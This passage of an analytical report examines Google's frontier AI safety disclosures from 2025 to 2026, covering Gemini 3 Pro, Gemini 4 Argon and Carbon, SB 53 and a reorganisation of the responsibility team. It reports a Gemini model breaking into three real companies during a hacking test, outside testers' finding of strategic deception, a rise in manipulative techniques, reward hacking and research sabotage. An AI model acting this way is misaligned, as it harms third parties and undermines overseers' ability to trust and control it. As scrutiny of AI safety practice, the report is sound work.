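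California acted first, when its governor signed SB 53 a month after the letter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that since 1 January 2026 developers have had to meet the law's requirements, which include publishing a transparency report, by the time they deploy a new or substantially changed frontier model. The state's attorney general can enforce the law through civil penalties.

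That sets a deadline, which none of the three pledges did. Under SB 53, a report three weeks after deployment would be late. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the report must also cover the developer's risk assessments, whether third parties took part in them and whether the model reached any risk thresholds. A developer that used no outside testers can comply by saying so. Google might argue that SB 53 has replaced its White House pledges, which were to last only until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect.

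The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google has signed, is stricter about testing and looser about publication. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. They report on a model's safety to the EU's AI Office before placing it on the market, but have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

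## From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4: later releases and a test that reached real companies

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*, gives the same date for the model's card. That month Google also published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate 25-page document on severe risks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had put its results on such risks in the model card and the technical report, weeks after the release.

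### Gemini 3 Pro

Google ran its full set of early warning evaluations and concluded that the model had reached none of the critical capability levels, the thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Outside groups, unnamed in the report, also tested it in every risk area using their own methods.

| Risk area | Google's finding | Outside testers' finding |
|---|---|---|
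| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accurate and occasionally actionable answers, generally not new or detailed enough to help much | Saves time for trained users in chemistry and biology, little use to others; "moderate" potential for radiological and nuclear misuse |
| Hacking | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 simulated full attacks | Faster than people at some well-defined tasks, weaker on hard ones |
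| Manipulation | Changed people's minds more than written arguments did on most measures, but no significant change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Few overtly harmful answers to about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism |
| Automating AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5 on some tasks, well below the alert threshold | Better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research, but unreliable at complex sabotage |
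| Deception | Solved 1 of 4 stealth and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges | "Substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances |

The outside groups worked on a slightly earlier version of the model, and Google used their findings when it decided whether the model had reached a threshold and whether to deploy it. By Google's account, outsiders tested Gemini 3 Pro before its release, though the company gave no dates for the work. Google has never shown that outsiders tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release.

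The model solved nearly twice as many hard hacking challenges as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google acknowledged that the comparison was uneven, since it had given the new model higher step limits and more tools, including web search. In two of the 11 challenges it solved, the model found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts counted both because they judged that the model could probably have solved them without the shortcut.

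The result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold for hacking. Google's conclusion that the model was still below the critical level depends heavily on the 13 newer challenges, in which a model has to carry out every stage of an attack. This is sensible to measure because a real attacker needs all the stages to work. But the results were preliminary, and Google published little about them.

The finding on weapons is harder to interpret because Google had changed the standard since its previous models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and at first Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions. Google explained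 that version 3 of its framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The new version may well be, but readers cannot tell how much of the safer result comes from the model and how much from the new threshold.

The most worrying result came from outside testers looking for deception. Google's experts accepted that the behaviour could affect users in rare situations when the model acts on their behalf. They thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. That is a fair argument about Gemini 3 Pro, but it depends on the model lacking those skills and will not hold for a more capable model with the same tendency.

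Google named some of its testers three weeks after the release. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among those that tested Google's models, "including Gemini 3". Google had named the same three firms for Gemini 2.5.

The post was mainly about a new memorandum with UK AISI, the British government body that tests advanced models. It extends Google's work with UK AISI from testing to research, with shared access to Google's models and data and joint publications. One project is on ways to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Others will study how chatbots affect people's wellbeing and how AI might change the labour market.

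Isaac and Larter wrote that Google had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. They did not say whether the institute had tested Gemini 3. They also did not promise it access to future models before release, though it had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did.

### Gemini 3.5 Flash

According to a July 2026 observation, no comparable report had appeared for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google had released in May. This is wrong if it means that the model had no safety document at all, because Google DeepMind lists a model card for it dated 19 May 2026. That date is when Google published or last updated the card, so the first version appeared no later than that.

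It is less clear whether Google ever published a separate framework report like the one for Gemini 3 Pro, because the list covers only model cards. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google says it reassesses later versions of a frontier model only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Google could argue that a Flash model did not qualify.

That argument was easier to make for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because Google had tested the stronger 2.5 Pro. The list has no card for a Gemini 3.5 Pro. The nearest Pro model is Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, so Google would have had to show that 3.5 Flash was no more dangerous than a model from an earlier generation.

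### The May 2026 test

Also in May 2026, a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test that Irregular, an outside security firm, was running for Google. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model's task was to retrieve information from software belonging to a fictional company. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the model had internet access, which Irregular said it was not supposed to have.

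In one case, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two, it found login details in a public repository and used them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the model treated the real websites as part of the exercise.

Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the targets were real, and that it did no damage. Stopping was the right response, but the model had already gained access. Neither article describes how many signs the model had passed over before it recognised that the companies were real.

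The Gemini 3 Pro report offers one possible explanation. Google found transcripts in which that model noted that it was probably in an artificial environment, and in one it attributed an odd timestamp to a possible "simulation artifact". A model that expects to be in a test might explain away evidence that it is not. This explanation is tentative because Google has not said which Gemini model was involved in May.

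Irregular told the affected laboratories about the problem in late July, so Google learned of the break-ins roughly two months or more after they happened. Google kept them from the public until Friday 18 September, when it confirmed them after *The Wall Street Journal* first reported them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. In the statements Sabin and TechSpot reported, she did not explain why Google had waited. The 2018 safety principle did not require Google to announce such incidents, but eight weeks of silence is hard to reconcile with the newer promise of "sharing our learnings with the ecosystem". The details would have been useful to other companies using the same testing firm.

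The incident is most relevant to the promise to test AI in constrained environments in "appropriate" cases. Google could decide which cases qualified, but it is hard to think of a more appropriate one than a model practising break-ins. The environment did not contain the model, so the test fell short of the 2018 standard.

Google's share of the blame is less certain. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. But a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically did involve internet access. If that is right, Google was relying on constraints it had not made sure of. A company that promises constrained testing has to check the constraints even when a contractor builds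 the environment.

Google had left tasks that needed the internet out of its own tests. Adding a web search tool to the Gemini 3 Pro hacking tests made them more realistic. A more realistic test is more informative, but a mistake in its set-up has more serious consequences.

The incident also shows a risk of external testing. Sabin describes the exercise as routine testing before deployment, which Google's critics had wanted in 2025. Outside testers can be more independent than a company's own staff, but using them means that a second organisation also has to get security right.

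### Gemini 4 Argon

Google handled the release of its next flagship very differently from that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026. Google said the same day that it would withhold Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The first users were cyber defenders, people who protect computer systems, whom Google had admitted to its Fairwind Program. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that they received the model without its cyber guardrails. The aim is to let defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a comparable tool. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026), Google said that Argon had already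 found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

Developers, businesses and consumers got the model about two weeks later. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October. The model card has the same date, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out with them. This time the public got the safety results at about the same time as the model.

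Google stated that it could not rule out that Argon had reached critical capability levels in biology and cybersecurity, which is a weaker claim than finding that it had. The Gemini 3 Pro report explains that Google leaves a safety margin because its tests have limits, and that if the evidence does not exclude a critical level, Google adds safeguards as though the model might have reached it. Still, this was a significant change from November 2025, when Google was confident that Gemini 3 Pro was below every critical level.

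The report describes several layers of safeguards:

- training the model to behave safely
- checks and interventions while the model is in use
- monitoring after launch, with action against accounts that misuse the model
- "AI control", which means monitoring the model's own actions and preventing harmful ones
- restricted access for trusted users, through the Fairwind Program

Google also tested whether the safeguards for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm covered the dangerous requests they were meant to catch, and how well they withstood jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions.

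For the defenders who used Argon without cyber guardrails, the main protection was Google's choice of whom to admit. That is a reasonable safeguard if the vetting is good, but outsiders had the least restricted version two weeks before the report appeared. Version 3.1 of the framework may exempt a release to a few trusted testers from prior risk assessment, but only if the risk is low. A model that might be at a critical level for hacking is hard to call low-risk, so Google should have finished its assessment by 30 September, though the date of the report does not establish whether it had.

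The Argon report is more than three times as long as the Gemini 3 Pro report, and it fills some gaps in the earlier documents. It has a section on monitoring after launch, which the Gemini 2.5 safety chapter left out, though it is less than a page long. It also has separate sections on external testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation.

A long chapter covers loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Google found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, but reported that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans stayed involved.

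Google had meanwhile changed how it classifies deceptive abilities. The Gemini 3 Pro report compared the model's stealth and situational awareness with critical capability levels, on an exploratory basis. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts these abilities under a tracked capability level, the lower tier of threshold. This change, like the one to the weapons threshold in 2025, makes it harder to follow a risk from one Gemini generation to the next.

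### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Carbon on 28 October, two weeks after Argon's wider release. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presented it as the company's strongest model, with particular skill in cybersecurity and long tasks. Google again began with a small group of defenders. It also put Carbon through the US government's voluntary pre-release testing process while it refined the guardrails, according to Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026).

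The government testing is an improvement on 2025, when Google did not answer Fortune's question about American testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google disclosed the government's role in testing Carbon before the public could use the model.

Google published less about what testers found. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a summary of the launch, lists benchmark scores from Google's own tests, including 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro and 54.8% on ExploitGym with the guardrails off. These scores measure the model's skill at security work. The figure closest to a safety result is a 0.0% success rate for attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. In a different test of the same weakness, the most effective attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked in 63.8% of scenarios.

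*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) reports that Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, 13 days after announcing it. Google DeepMind's list of model cards has no card for Carbon in an edition whose latest entry is from 5 November, so Google seems to have begun the restricted release without one. A card published with the general release would still have been in time for the public and for the California law that requires a report by deployment. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a lower-cost model for complex coding and analysis on 18 November, too late for its card to appear in that edition of the list.

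### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

In early September 2026, while Google was preparing Gemini 4, about 90 members of its AI responsibility team were due to move from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT that cites Quartz, reports that the team assesses models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically.

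The move was part of wider changes at the laboratory. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that it was restructuring after delays to its models and several prominent departures.

Several members of the team feared losing their independence and their access to DeepMind's developers. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports a further concern that the team would be less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports much the same fears.

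Google said it was bringing its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over models and products. Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, said that the team's work would not change and that it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind. She also said that publishing research externally would remain important.

In Google's favour, assessors who don't report to the people building a model may find it easier to deliver bad news, and Google has long kept its release tests separate from the development team. But part of Global Affairs' job is to present Google favourably to governments, and a damaging test result makes that harder. The Argon report came out the month after the planned move, which suggests that publication did not suffer immediately. However, Google may have done much of the testing for that report under the old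 arrangement, so later models will be a better guide to the move's effects.

### Manipulation, shortcuts and cautious design

The promise to design systems to be "appropriately cautious" concerns how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. To test one such tendency, Google had a chatbot play a user with a decision to make and counted how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide.

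Google saw no evidence that the extra manipulation made the model better at changing people's minds, and it promised to keep monitoring the behaviour. It gave no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much more manipulative the newer model was than the older one.

Google also published an example of reward hacking, in which a model pursues a good score instead of doing the task well. With little time left in an AI research test, Gemini 3 Pro planned to have its work scored once more in case it got a lucky result.

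Other checks were more reassuring. Google looked for cases where the model had deliberately performed badly to avoid seeming dangerous, and found none. It also judged the model's written reasoning comprehensible in 99.98% of transcripts, which makes bad behaviour easier to catch.

By October 2026 Google was giving this kind of behaviour more attention. The alignment assessment in the Argon report has a separate section on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", whereas the Gemini 3 Pro report mentioned shortcuts and reward hacking only in passing.
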